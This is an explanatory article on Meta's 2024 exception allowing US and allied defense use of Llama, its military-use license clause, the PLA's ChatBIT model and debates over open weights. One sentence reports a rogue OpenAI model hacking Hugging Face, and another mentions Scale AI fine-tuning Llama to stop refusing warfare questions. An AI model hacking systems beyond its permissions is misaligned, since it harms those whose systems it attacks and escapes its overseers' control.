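# Meta's Opening of Llama to US Government and Defense Use

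## What Meta permitted in November 2024, and what Llama's terms said

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has released versions of it since 2023. On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, could use Llama, as could their private contractors. The terms that every Llama user accepts forbid military use, so Meta had to make an exception. Three days earlier Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a military question-answering model, ChatBIT, from a Llama model without Meta's permission.

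### Open weights and the Llama license

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, which is what "open weights" means. Meta prefers the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative rejects that term in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* because Llama's license rules out some fields of use, which the Initiative's definition of open source does not allow.

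A hosted model, by contrast, runs on servers controlled by its maker or a cloud company, which can refuse a customer or cut one off. Meta cannot cut off access to a copy of Llama that someone has downloaded. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells developers that it has no access to a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless they send them to Meta or publish them. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host Llama for customers who would rather not run it themselves. These companies control access to the models they host and may add their own terms.

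Open weights also make it easy to fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task. For example, a hospital might use medical notes, and an army might use its doctrine manuals. The Llama license expressly allows users to modify the model and, as between them and Meta, gives them ownership of their modifications.

Meta keeps a contract with Llama's users. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which covered the newest Llama models at the time of the announcement, binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model. It grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and redistribute Llama. In return, users must obey the acceptable use policy, a separate list of forbidden uses that the license incorporates by reference. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the license, and the user must then delete the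 model and stop using it. Disputes go to California courts.

Developers also try to build such policies into the models themselves. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, notes that many developers use human feedback in training to make answers that violate their policies less likely. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 named the risks it wanted this training to reduce: criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice in areas such as medicine and finance. Military use was not listed, so Llama 2's ban on it seems to have depended largely on the contract.

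### The military clause

Meta barred military use from the start. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, which came with the first model in early 2023, allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes", nuclear technology and surveillance. With Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta let businesses use the model, moved the military ban into a new acceptable use policy and dropped the separate ban on surveillance. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the military clause has kept that form since. The policy also forbids use for anything covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's export rules for weapons and military technology.

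Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause word for word. By September 2024, Meta had expanded the clause in its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 to include activities covered by two US laws against biological and chemical weapons. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) keeps the longer version.

How far the clause reaches is arguable. Military use is listed as an example under a general ban on assisting "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". A lawyer could argue that summarizing a repair manual for an air force endangers nobody and so was never forbidden. The policy also bars use in the operation of critical infrastructure, and Meta reads that item in roughly this way. It explains in its FAQ that a company running such infrastructure may still use Llama for other work. The FAQ has no similar explanation for armed forces, and when Reuters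 asked about ChatBIT, Meta took the broad view, on which the user's identity is enough to forbid a use, whatever the task. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that "any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized".

The clause also makes no distinction between one country's forces and another's. As written, it bound the Pentagon as much as the PLA.

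### The announcement

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and formerly Britain's deputy prime minister, announced the change in a blog post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He wrote that Meta was "pleased to confirm" that it was making Llama available to US agencies, among them those working on defense and national security, and to the private companies supporting their work. He named no defense agency. He did name fourteen companies that would bring Llama to government:

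- the cloud, software and data companies Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake
- the consultancies and government contractors Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte and Leidos
- Lockheed Martin and Anduril, which make weapons, and Palantir and Scale AI, which supply the military with data and AI software

The list was open-ended ("companies including"), so other firms may have had the same permission.

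Most of the uses Clegg described did not directly involve combat. Oracle was building a system on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using Llama to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it in their secure clouds for sensitive government data, and IBM was bringing it to national security agencies' own data centers. Clegg also suggested that language models could help with logistics, tracing terrorist financing and cyber defense. Scale AI had the plainly military project, a fine-tuned version of Llama named Defense Llama, which it was developing for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

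Clegg attached no conditions to any of this. He wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law, and he cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023. Bloomberg reported that Meta would have no say in how the agencies or its partners used Llama, in a story republished by NDTV as *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024).

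In the same story, a Meta spokesperson confirmed the first extension, which let similar agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand use Llama. Together with the United States, these countries make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership. Clegg's post had mentioned only America's "closest allies", without naming them. Bloomberg pointed out that Israel was not included.

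### How the exception works

Clegg did not mention the military clause. Reporters, including those at Bloomberg and the Deccan Herald, described the announcement as an exception to the policy. The Deccan Herald also called it a shift from Meta's earlier position.

Meta did not rewrite the policy to match. In August 2026 its website still carried the Llama 3 policy, which kept the military clause and exempted no government. The Llama 4 terms are more significant, because Meta issued them five months after the announcement and could easily have included the new permission. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) again incorporates the acceptable use policy, and neither document names an exempt country, agency or contractor. Meta does set some of these terms by location, since the Llama 4 policy denies people and companies based in the European Union the rights to models that handle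 images as well as text.

So the exception exists outside the public contract. The best clue to how it works is in the FAQ, where Meta invites any "government agency, government partner, or other entity" to email a detailed request if the license or policy prohibits its intended use. Meta promises to consider these requests case by case. The invitation was on the site in August 2026, but it is not clear whether agencies used the same route in November 2024. The legal arrangement can be simple. Since Meta would be the one enforcing the license, it can agree not to enforce one clause against a particular user, or grant that user a separate license. A public statement by a senior executive probably gave agency lawyers much of the assurance they needed.

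Meta appears never to have published the terms. They are not in Clegg's post, the license, the policy or the FAQ. In September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, arranged government-wide access to Llama. Its release describes access in line with the government's "needs and legal requirements" but gives no license terms (GSA, 2025).

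This matters because defense work could violate other clauses of the policy besides the military one. One forbids "weapon development" in connection with guns and illegal weapons, and another forbids operating transportation technologies and heavy machinery. Unlike the Llama 3 policy, the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 policies also prohibit deliberately removing the model's safety measures. Scale AI had trained Llama 3 to stop refusing questions about warfare, and a contractor who wanted to do the same to Llama 4 would arguably need permission for that too. It is unknown whether the exception covers any of these clauses, whether Meta can withdraw it, or whether it carries over automatically from one Llama model to the next.

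### Whether the ChatBIT report prompted the move

Reuters published its report on a Friday, and Meta made its announcement the following Monday. Damage control is unlikely to fully explain the announcement, given the timing of earlier work by Meta and its partners.

On 30 October, two days before the Reuters report, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government", according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024). He did not mention defense in that remark, so by itself it shows only that Meta was already pursuing government use.

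The partners' products are better evidence that work with Llama began before the announcement. Scale AI demonstrated its military version of Llama 3 to a DefenseScoop reporter on the day of the announcement (*Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users*, 2024). Scale AI had fine-tuned the model "over the last year", and Dan Tadross, its head of federal delivery, said that people in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field of warfare, could already use it on certain networks. The year is probably a loose figure, since Llama 3 came out only in April 2024. Even so, Scale AI could not have trained the model on military doctrine and installed it on classified networks in a few days. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on the same day that its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool for processing large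 amounts of data on the company's own premises. Meyer (2024) reasonably concluded in Fortune, in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, that Meta could hardly have put together so many partnerships in a couple of days.

The Llama 3 policy forbade military use throughout the months when Scale AI was adapting the model for soldiers and intelligence officers. Either Scale AI breached the license, or Meta had privately given permission some time before November. Private permission seems much more likely, because Meta then promoted Scale AI as a partner and, as Meyer notes, was an investor in it. Clegg's word "confirm" also fits this explanation. If so, the exception already existed when Meta made it public on 4 November.

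ChatBIT may still have played a smaller role. In a story that ran in the Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of Meta said that executives already feared harsh regulation of open models and that the Reuters report had heightened those fears. Meta also knew about the report before the public did, because Reuters had interviewed Montgomery for it, though how long before is unclear. The company could have brought a planned announcement forward or sharpened its language about China. Meyer doubted that the report caused the announcement, but thought Meta was partly motivated by a wish to head off that sort of reaction.

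There were other reasons to act that week. The presidential election was a day away, and in October the Biden administration had issued a national security memorandum on AI with new directives for the Pentagon and other agencies. On 4 November itself, DefenseScoop reported, OpenAI announced its first limited ChatGPT Enterprise partnership with the Defense Department. Meta does not seem to have said when it decided on the exception or when it first told Scale AI to go ahead.

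## The main views of the decision

Most people who publicly supported or opposed Meta's decision already had a position on open weights or military AI, and several had published theirs before the exception became public. Much of the argument is therefore about wider questions, such as whether companies should publish powerful models.

### The case for American open models

Clegg's main argument was about standards. He expected the world to settle on an open foundation for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and to build it into infrastructure, manufacturing and finance "whether the United States engages or not". He said China was investing heavily to get ahead. On this reasoning, American companies that kept their weights private would make a Chinese standard more likely. Clegg added that use by US agencies would help establish the American standard, but he did not explain how. Presumably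 contractors would build tools around Llama, and foreign governments would take the Pentagon's choice as a recommendation.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, made the practical argument in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) that an agency can run Llama on its own machines, so its secrets never pass through an AI supplier. It can also fine-tune the model on classified data, use it at various levels of classification and put versions on devices in the field.

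A downloaded model is also hard to take away. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic it needed a license to export two of its hosted models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide. No one could have disabled a copy of Llama on an Australian government server this way.

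Three months before Meta's announcement, Masao Dahlgren made an independent defense case for open models in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper was most persuasive on maintenance. A model inside a military system may need retuning as conditions change. Other companies can't easily do that work if the model's maker keeps the weights secret, but open weights let the Pentagon invite competing bids. Dahlgren compared this with aircraft, where the armed forces have learned to demand the technical data needed for repairs. The Army rejected a bid for its new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder did not fully meet such requirements.

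Dahlgren also thought open models could keep a few companies from dominating the market, and that agencies might not have to certify a model's developer as well as the contractor who builds on it. Outsiders could also inspect the weights for flaws. But he called his evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to compare open and closed models and measure the effect on costs.

Kaplan's argument does not require public release, since the Pentagon's secrets would be just as safe if Meta gave it a private copy of the weights and published nothing. Dahlgren's does, because competition and outside inspection depend on many people having the weights.

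The hardest objection for Clegg to answer is that China may be winning the contest anyway. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Chinese companies were leading in open-weight models, with systems from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek rivaling the best American ones. Meta had changed strategy after the poor reception of Llama 4. When a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. This supports Clegg's belief that people will need open models, but suggests that those models may be Chinese.

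Zuckerberg conceded part of this in "The Future is for Everyone", an essay he published the same month alongside a small open model, Muse Glimmer. He wrote that foreign labs had an advantage because American labs face more restrictions on training data, and he urged Washington to reduce those restrictions. He opposed restricting foreign open models and did not think doing so would work. He also objected to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, read this as a criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has a commercial interest here. Its recent models had fallen short of those companies' models, and Nolan suggested that openness gave Meta a way to stand out and a political argument for support.

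### US government policy on open weights

The US government has so far not restricted American open-weight models, though its reasons have changed. In its 2024 report, the Commerce Department under President Biden advised against restrictions, though in a passage that Dahlgren quotes, officials found it "too difficult to conclude" whether open models added more risk than benefit. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards, which is close to Clegg's argument. Kaplan cited the plan in support of Meta's position.

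The administration also exempted open models from its voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced AI, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This is lighter treatment, but not the active help Zuckerberg wanted. Two weeks later, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

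In July 2026 the US government was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open models, and the Little Tech Association wrote to senior officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which describes the letter, raises a problem for US allies, who may value open weights as insurance against losing access to hosted American models. If Washington also starts regulating which foreign open models its allies may use, both options will depend on the same government.

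### The case that open release arms rivals

Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published his criticism on 1 November 2024, the day of the Reuters report. Meta had not yet announced the exception, so he was objecting to the way it had released Llama. In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) argued that ChatBIT showed the weakness of releasing technology on trust. The PLA's researchers had used Llama in a way its license forbade, and he called such restrictions "paper tigers".

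Cheung strengthened his argument by citing, besides ChatBIT, work with Llama by researchers at two large Chinese arms companies, AVIC and NORINCO. He also explained why adapting the model is cheap. Meta has already paid for the expensive initial training. With a technique called low-rank adaptation, researchers leave most of the model as it is and train a small set of added numbers, which shift its answers toward military subjects. Cheung concluded that open models needed stronger oversight, though he did not say who should provide it or how.

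Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the episode showed the need for export controls under a bill called the ENFORCE Act, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party also publicly noted the report, according to Meyer.

Annemarie Mugisa Acen preferred international rules. In *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), written for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, she proposed that governments use existing summits on military AI to agree on early warning of suspicious uses and on voluntary disclosure. She considered Meta's exception part of the problem because it showed how hard it is to hold companies to their own principles. She admitted that governments would struggle to enforce a binding agreement.

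William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that anyone could keep China from using Llama. Meta replied that China hardly needed it. The company called the role of one "outdated" model "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American companies.

Later evidence favors Meta on this point, some of it from Cheung himself. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found from procurement documents that the PLA was adopting Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Withholding the next Llama would do little to stop the PLA from using those models.

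The Jamestown Foundation has since argued that American models still matter because Chinese developers build some of their own by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. But distillation also works on hosted models, so it is a poor argument against publishing weights in particular. *Mind the Gap*, by three critics of military AI (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), called it futile to debate the publication of weights, since attackers can copy a model's behavior by questioning it. That seems too strong, because a download gives away the model itself, while copying it through its answers takes work and the maker may notice.

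None of these replies justifies the military clause. If no one can keep American AI from China, or if China does not need it, a license term achieves even less than an export control would.

### Objections to military use

Heidy Khlaaf, one of the three critics and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, thinks language models are unfit for targeting, regardless of which company supplies them. They invent facts, and she expects them to do badly in the unfamiliar situations that arise in war because they are poor at tasks unlike those in their training data. In a statement about Anthropic's and OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon, Khlaaf said their accuracy is often around 50%. That figure cannot apply to every model and task, since error rates vary with both, and summarizing a repair manual, for example, is much easier than identifying a target.

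Khlaaf's argument about human checking is harder to answer. Armed forces usually promise that a person will review the model's output. But in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, she said that when a model draws on thousands of pieces of data, no person could check them all to see whether the answer was wrong. People also tend to trust a machine's answer. She therefore sees little practical difference between software that advises on targets and a weapon that chooses its own. Better models would not remove this problem and might make it worse, because people check less carefully when mistakes are rare.

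Khlaaf and colleagues also opposed building military systems on commercial models. These models contain personal data that armies could use for surveillance and targeting, and an enemy can study the commercial model to find weaknesses in the military one. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that military and commercial models may need to be kept separate, the opposite of what Meta allowed a month later. Dahlgren thought public scrutiny would make open models safer because outsiders would find the flaws. Both views may be right, and much depends on how quickly fixes reach copies on classified networks.

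Scale AI had advertised Defense Llama with an invented exchange in which a user asks which guided bomb to drop on a concrete building. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Intercept (2024) that consulting the model in this way seemed to bypass military planners' legal obligations. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that a team of experts normally makes such decisions. He was also certain that no American targeting unit was using a language model to choose weapons. If he was right, Dorsey was objecting to a use that Scale AI advertised but the military had not yet adopted.

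Scale AI replied that the example was hypothetical and showed only that a customized model could answer military questions. The company's Dan Tadross told DefenseScoop that the risk of not adopting the technology was greater than that of adopting it "in a measured and responsible way". Scale AI had trained Defense Llama on military doctrine, humanitarian law and the Pentagon's rules. Tadross said ordinary models were of little use to an officer, who might ask for a plan and be told to seek a diplomatic solution.

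Tadross, who was selling a product, gave no estimate of either risk. He also expected the technology to let fewer headquarters staff handle more data and reach decisions faster. He offered this as a benefit, but it would worry Khlaaf, since it leaves fewer people with less time to notice an error.

Another complaint concerns people who never chose to do military work. In *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024), Zena Assaad of the Australian National University argued that Meta's move created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. Her argument has some factual support. Clegg credited the quality of open models to "the contributions of thousands of developers around the world", and those who worked on Llama did so under terms that forbade military use. Ordinary users of Meta's services also contributed. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of public documents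 about that model, reports that Meta trained it partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI assistant.

Llama came with a ban on military use, and Meta waived it without asking Llama's contributors. A defender of the decision could point out that Linux runs on Navy warships and that few of its contributors seem to mind, but Linux never came with such a ban.

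### The dispute over the name "open source"

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source software does not allow a license to restrict fields of use, so a license that bans military use does not qualify, even if the ban is well meant. The definition also forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The Initiative's newer definition for AI and a separate one from the Linux Foundation also require information about training data, and Meyer noted that Llama met neither definition.

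The military clause breaks the rule on fields of use. Exceptions by country also raise an issue under the rule on persons and groups, since a British officer may now use Llama to plan a supply convoy but a Brazilian officer may not. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government", so a country's rights under a supposedly open license may depend on its relations with Washington. One odd result is that Meta opened Llama to the French, German and Italian governments for national security in 2025, while Llama 4's public terms still barred ordinary companies in those countries from using it directly.

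Clegg wanted the world to build on an American standard because it would be open, transparent and accountable. The decision is hard to reconcile with that argument, because Meta decides who gets an exception and has not published the terms.

The name may also have legal consequences. US export rules have treated encryption software more leniently when its makers publish it without restricting redistribution. Meyer observed that Meta would not want the government to apply the same logic to AI, since Llama comes with restrictions.

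Some supporters of openness disagree with the Initiative. Acen praised the developers of BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, for releasing it with limits on its use. Such limits are common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists them for several well-known models, and DeepSeek's license also restricts military use.

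A license that met the Initiative's definition would treat all countries alike, with the drawback that the PLA would get the same permission as the Pentagon. Whether that matters depends on how much the ban on military use restricted the PLA in practice. Meta has since moved partway toward the Initiative's position by releasing one of its Muse models under a license without such a ban.

### Where the views part

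Much of the disagreement depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether the ban on military use ever restrained anyone. If not, Cheung was right about paper tigers, and Meta gave up little by waiving the ban. The second is whether the governments and contractors with permission gained anything from Llama that they could not have got elsewhere. If not, Kaplan and Tadross have little to weigh against the risks Khlaaf describes. Evidence cannot settle whether soldiers should use language models at all, or what "open source" should mean.

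## ChatBIT, and whether the ban on military use restrained anyone

ChatBIT's developers described their work in a public journal and named the Llama model they had used, so they evidently did not expect Meta's terms to cause them trouble. ChatBIT is therefore strong evidence that the ban did not deter the PLA, but much weaker evidence that Llama gave the PLA anything valuable.

### What the researchers built

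*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented ChatBIT in a journal published by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials presumably gave the model its name. One was at Minzu University in Beijing, and two were at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body.

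The researchers wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news sites and journals. They wrote that existing language models made up too much to be directly useful for this. So they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online, built a military dataset from them, and used it to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

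The researchers intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to supply reliable information for operational decisions, according to Pomfret and Pang. They planned to explore using it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether the PLA had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

Cheung reported that ChatBIT's military developers considered it ready to answer questions, analyze situations and support operations. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, warns that people who make or sell such tools in China's defense sector have an incentive to exaggerate. Judging by the public evidence, ChatBIT was a research prototype.

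### What the test measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had fine-tuned from a Llama model of the same size. They asked both models military questions and scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of word overlap with a reference answer. BLEU measures how much of the model's answer appears in the reference, and ROUGE measures the reverse. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

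None of these measures checks whether an answer is true. If the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Maryland", a model that wrongly answers "The laboratory is in Texas" matches four of the five words and scores 80% on ROUGE-1. A model that correctly answers "Adelphi, near Washington" scores zero.

ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L. These scales usually run to 100, so the margins look modest. Fine-tuning could produce them without making the model any more accurate, because a model trained on thousands of military answers learns their vocabulary and phrasing. If the test was in Chinese, as seems likely, some of the gain may simply reflect better Chinese. Cheung notes that Chinese researchers considered Llama's shortage of Chinese training text one of its main weaknesses.

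Cheung also describes two sample questions from the paper, which reveal more about accuracy. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also explained two Chinese measures for evaluating weapons in detail, while Vicuna's explanation was shallow. But the developers chose which examples to print, and two answers can't establish how often the model is right.

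Vicuna's makers had put Vicuna at about 90% of a leading chatbot's quality in a test of general conversation. Pomfret and Pang wrote, accurately enough, that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Some readers concluded from the coverage that ChatBIT itself was 90% as good as GPT-4. The result does not show that, because ChatBIT beat Vicuna on a test that measured something else.

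Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, since those trillions go into initial training, which Meta had already done, and fine-tuning needs far less. Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it on only about 70,000 conversations. Still, Pineau was probably right that such a small dataset could not add much new ability. Most of what ChatBIT could do must have come from Llama, which was already old by the time Reuters wrote about ChatBIT.

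### Which Llama model, and which ban

Accounts of ChatBIT differ on which model it was built on. Pomfret and Pang called it Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives Llama 2's release date as 18 July. The first model, then written LLaMA, came out in February. Another version of Pomfret and Pang's story refers only to "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung also wrote that the base was Llama 2, but the research paper he linked and the trillion tokens of training text he mentioned both belong to the first model. RSIS later repeated the claim that it was Llama 2.

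Zhang and colleagues call the base model "LLaMA-13B". ChatBIT was therefore very probably built on the first LLaMA, although researchers sometimes use "LLaMA" loosely for the whole family.

If ChatBIT was built on the first Llama model, the military clause introduced with Llama 2 did not apply to it. The first model's research-only license did, and it also banned military use. The researchers could argue that a journal article is non-commercial research, but a military intelligence tool plainly has a military purpose. Meta was therefore right that the PLA had no permission, though it probably cited the wrong policy to Reuters.

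The older license was stricter in several ways. It ended automatically on any breach. It also barred military use of "any data produced by the Software", so even training another military model on LLaMA's answers would have broken it. And it barred anyone on a US government list of restricted parties from using the model.

Meta also tried to control who got the first LLaMA by giving the weights only to researchers who applied, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. ChatBIT's makers may never have asked Meta for a copy or accepted its terms.

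### Other Chinese military and police work on Llama

Cheung found clearer violations of the military clause in papers that used Llama 2. Researchers at the arms company AVIC used the model in a simulation of air combat in which an aircraft defends itself by jamming enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and a second program, trained by trial and error, made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised reward scores, the points the simulation gives for successful jamming, by about 25 to 31%. The researchers set the scoring rules themselves, so the gain doesn't show that the system would work against a real radar.

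Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, another arms company, explored using the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, to control simulated troops in training exercises. The model would choose plans and write varied scripts for the troops, so they would react more realistically to terrain and enemy movements. Cheung describes the design but gives no test results.

The police work is less clearly a violation. Chinese researchers studied using Llama to summarize incident reports, sort events and help police decide where to respond first, including in the city of Yueqing. Only the first LLaMA license had a separate ban on surveillance, so whether this work broke the terms depends on which version the researchers used and what the system did with people's data.

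Patent applications are useful evidence because some were filed after the Reuters report. On 13 December 2024, six weeks after Meta publicly called any PLA use unauthorized, the Academy of Military Science applied to patent a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Haver found that the application mentions Llama alongside several other models. Its first named inventor, Geng Guotong, also co-wrote the ChatBIT paper. The team may have done the work earlier, but they still named Llama in an application filed after Meta's statement.

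Two months before that, the National University of Defense Technology had filed a patent application on satellite image processing, which repeatedly refers to small Llama models. Patent applications often list every model that might work, so a mention of Llama is weaker evidence than a finished system. Even so, at least four Chinese military or arms-industry bodies worked with Llama or planned to, and said so in writing.

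### What Meta could enforce

Meta told Reuters that it took measures to prevent misuse, but Pomfret and Pang reported no legal action against the researchers. They noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms on a public model.

The Stanford CRFM study of acceptable use policies explains why. A developer can't enforce a policy without learning that someone has broken it, which is hard once people run the model on their own machines. Meta learned of ChatBIT because its developers published a paper, and would probably never have learned of a similar model on a closed military network.

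The developer then needs a legal claim. The Llama license is a copyright license, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, Meta would have to rely on the license as a contract, which is harder to enforce against someone who got a leaked copy and never agreed to the terms. Modified models raise another problem because people pass them on to others, and some legal scholars doubt that developers can sue those later recipients. By early 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 license.

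Even a victory in court would achieve little against the PLA, because a California judge has no obvious way to make a military institute in Beijing delete its copy of Llama.

Stanford CRFM also found that developers of open models prohibit an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. Meta's policy was among the longest, with 44. One explanation it offers is that a ban has less downside for a developer that cannot enforce it against individual users. Meta may have had other reasons for the military clause, such as reassuring its staff and the public, but this explanation fits how easily Meta later waived the clause for governments it favored.

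The ban had the least effect on the foreign military that Meta most wanted to exclude, but it probably did restrain some American and allied companies before November 2024. Nobody seems to have counted how many. Stanford CRFM expects private companies to obey such policies because breaking them carries legal risk, and most other users have no wish to do what the policies forbid. A defense contractor has lawyers, assets in the United States and a reputation to protect. American contractors would not have needed an exception if they had felt free to ignore the ban.

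Meta would have had more control over Llama if it had kept the model on its own servers, but not complete control. In 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many collected by the Jamestown Foundation, and found that military-linked researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Researchers at a university close to China's arms industry used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a system that monitors social media, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

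Keeping a model on its developer's servers did create one obstacle that Llama's license did not. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran that model inside military networks. With Llama, they could have skipped the GPT-3.5 summaries and run Llama directly on those networks.

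### The PLA's turn to Chinese models

The PLA had Chinese alternatives while its researchers were experimenting with Llama. DataExa, a company that claims several PLA bodies as clients, announced a military model in 2023. The company's development platform included Llama, but Haver found that the intelligence chatbot in its promotional video ran on ChatGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University. In October 2024, a NORINCO research academy also chose ChatGLM as the basis for a military intelligence model, two months after researchers elsewhere in the group had presented their work on Llama 2.

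DeepSeek then became the PLA's most visible supplier. Haver counted more than 150 references to it in military and arms-industry purchasing records by late May 2025. The earliest records dated from February, and most from between March and May. References to ChatGLM and Alibaba's Qwen models were much rarer. Taiwan News (2025), summarizing a Reuters investigation, reported about a dozen PLA-linked tenders that mentioned DeepSeek that year. The counts are not comparable, since Haver's includes repeated references to the same documents, but both sources reported rapid adoption.

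The uses also moved closer to combat. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025) reports that in February 2025 NORINCO unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers per hour. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes another purchasing document, this one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

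The most recent evidence comes from a November 2026 investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the PLA wanted servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network where personnel practice attacks and defense, and asked for help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". These notices show what the military wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify any live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

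Analysts attribute the shift to a push for "algorithmic sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign technology. Meta's license does not seem to have been a factor. DeepSeek has also released models under terms that restrict military use, and the PLA adopted its models anyway. DeepSeek may have given permission privately, much as Meta did for the Pentagon.

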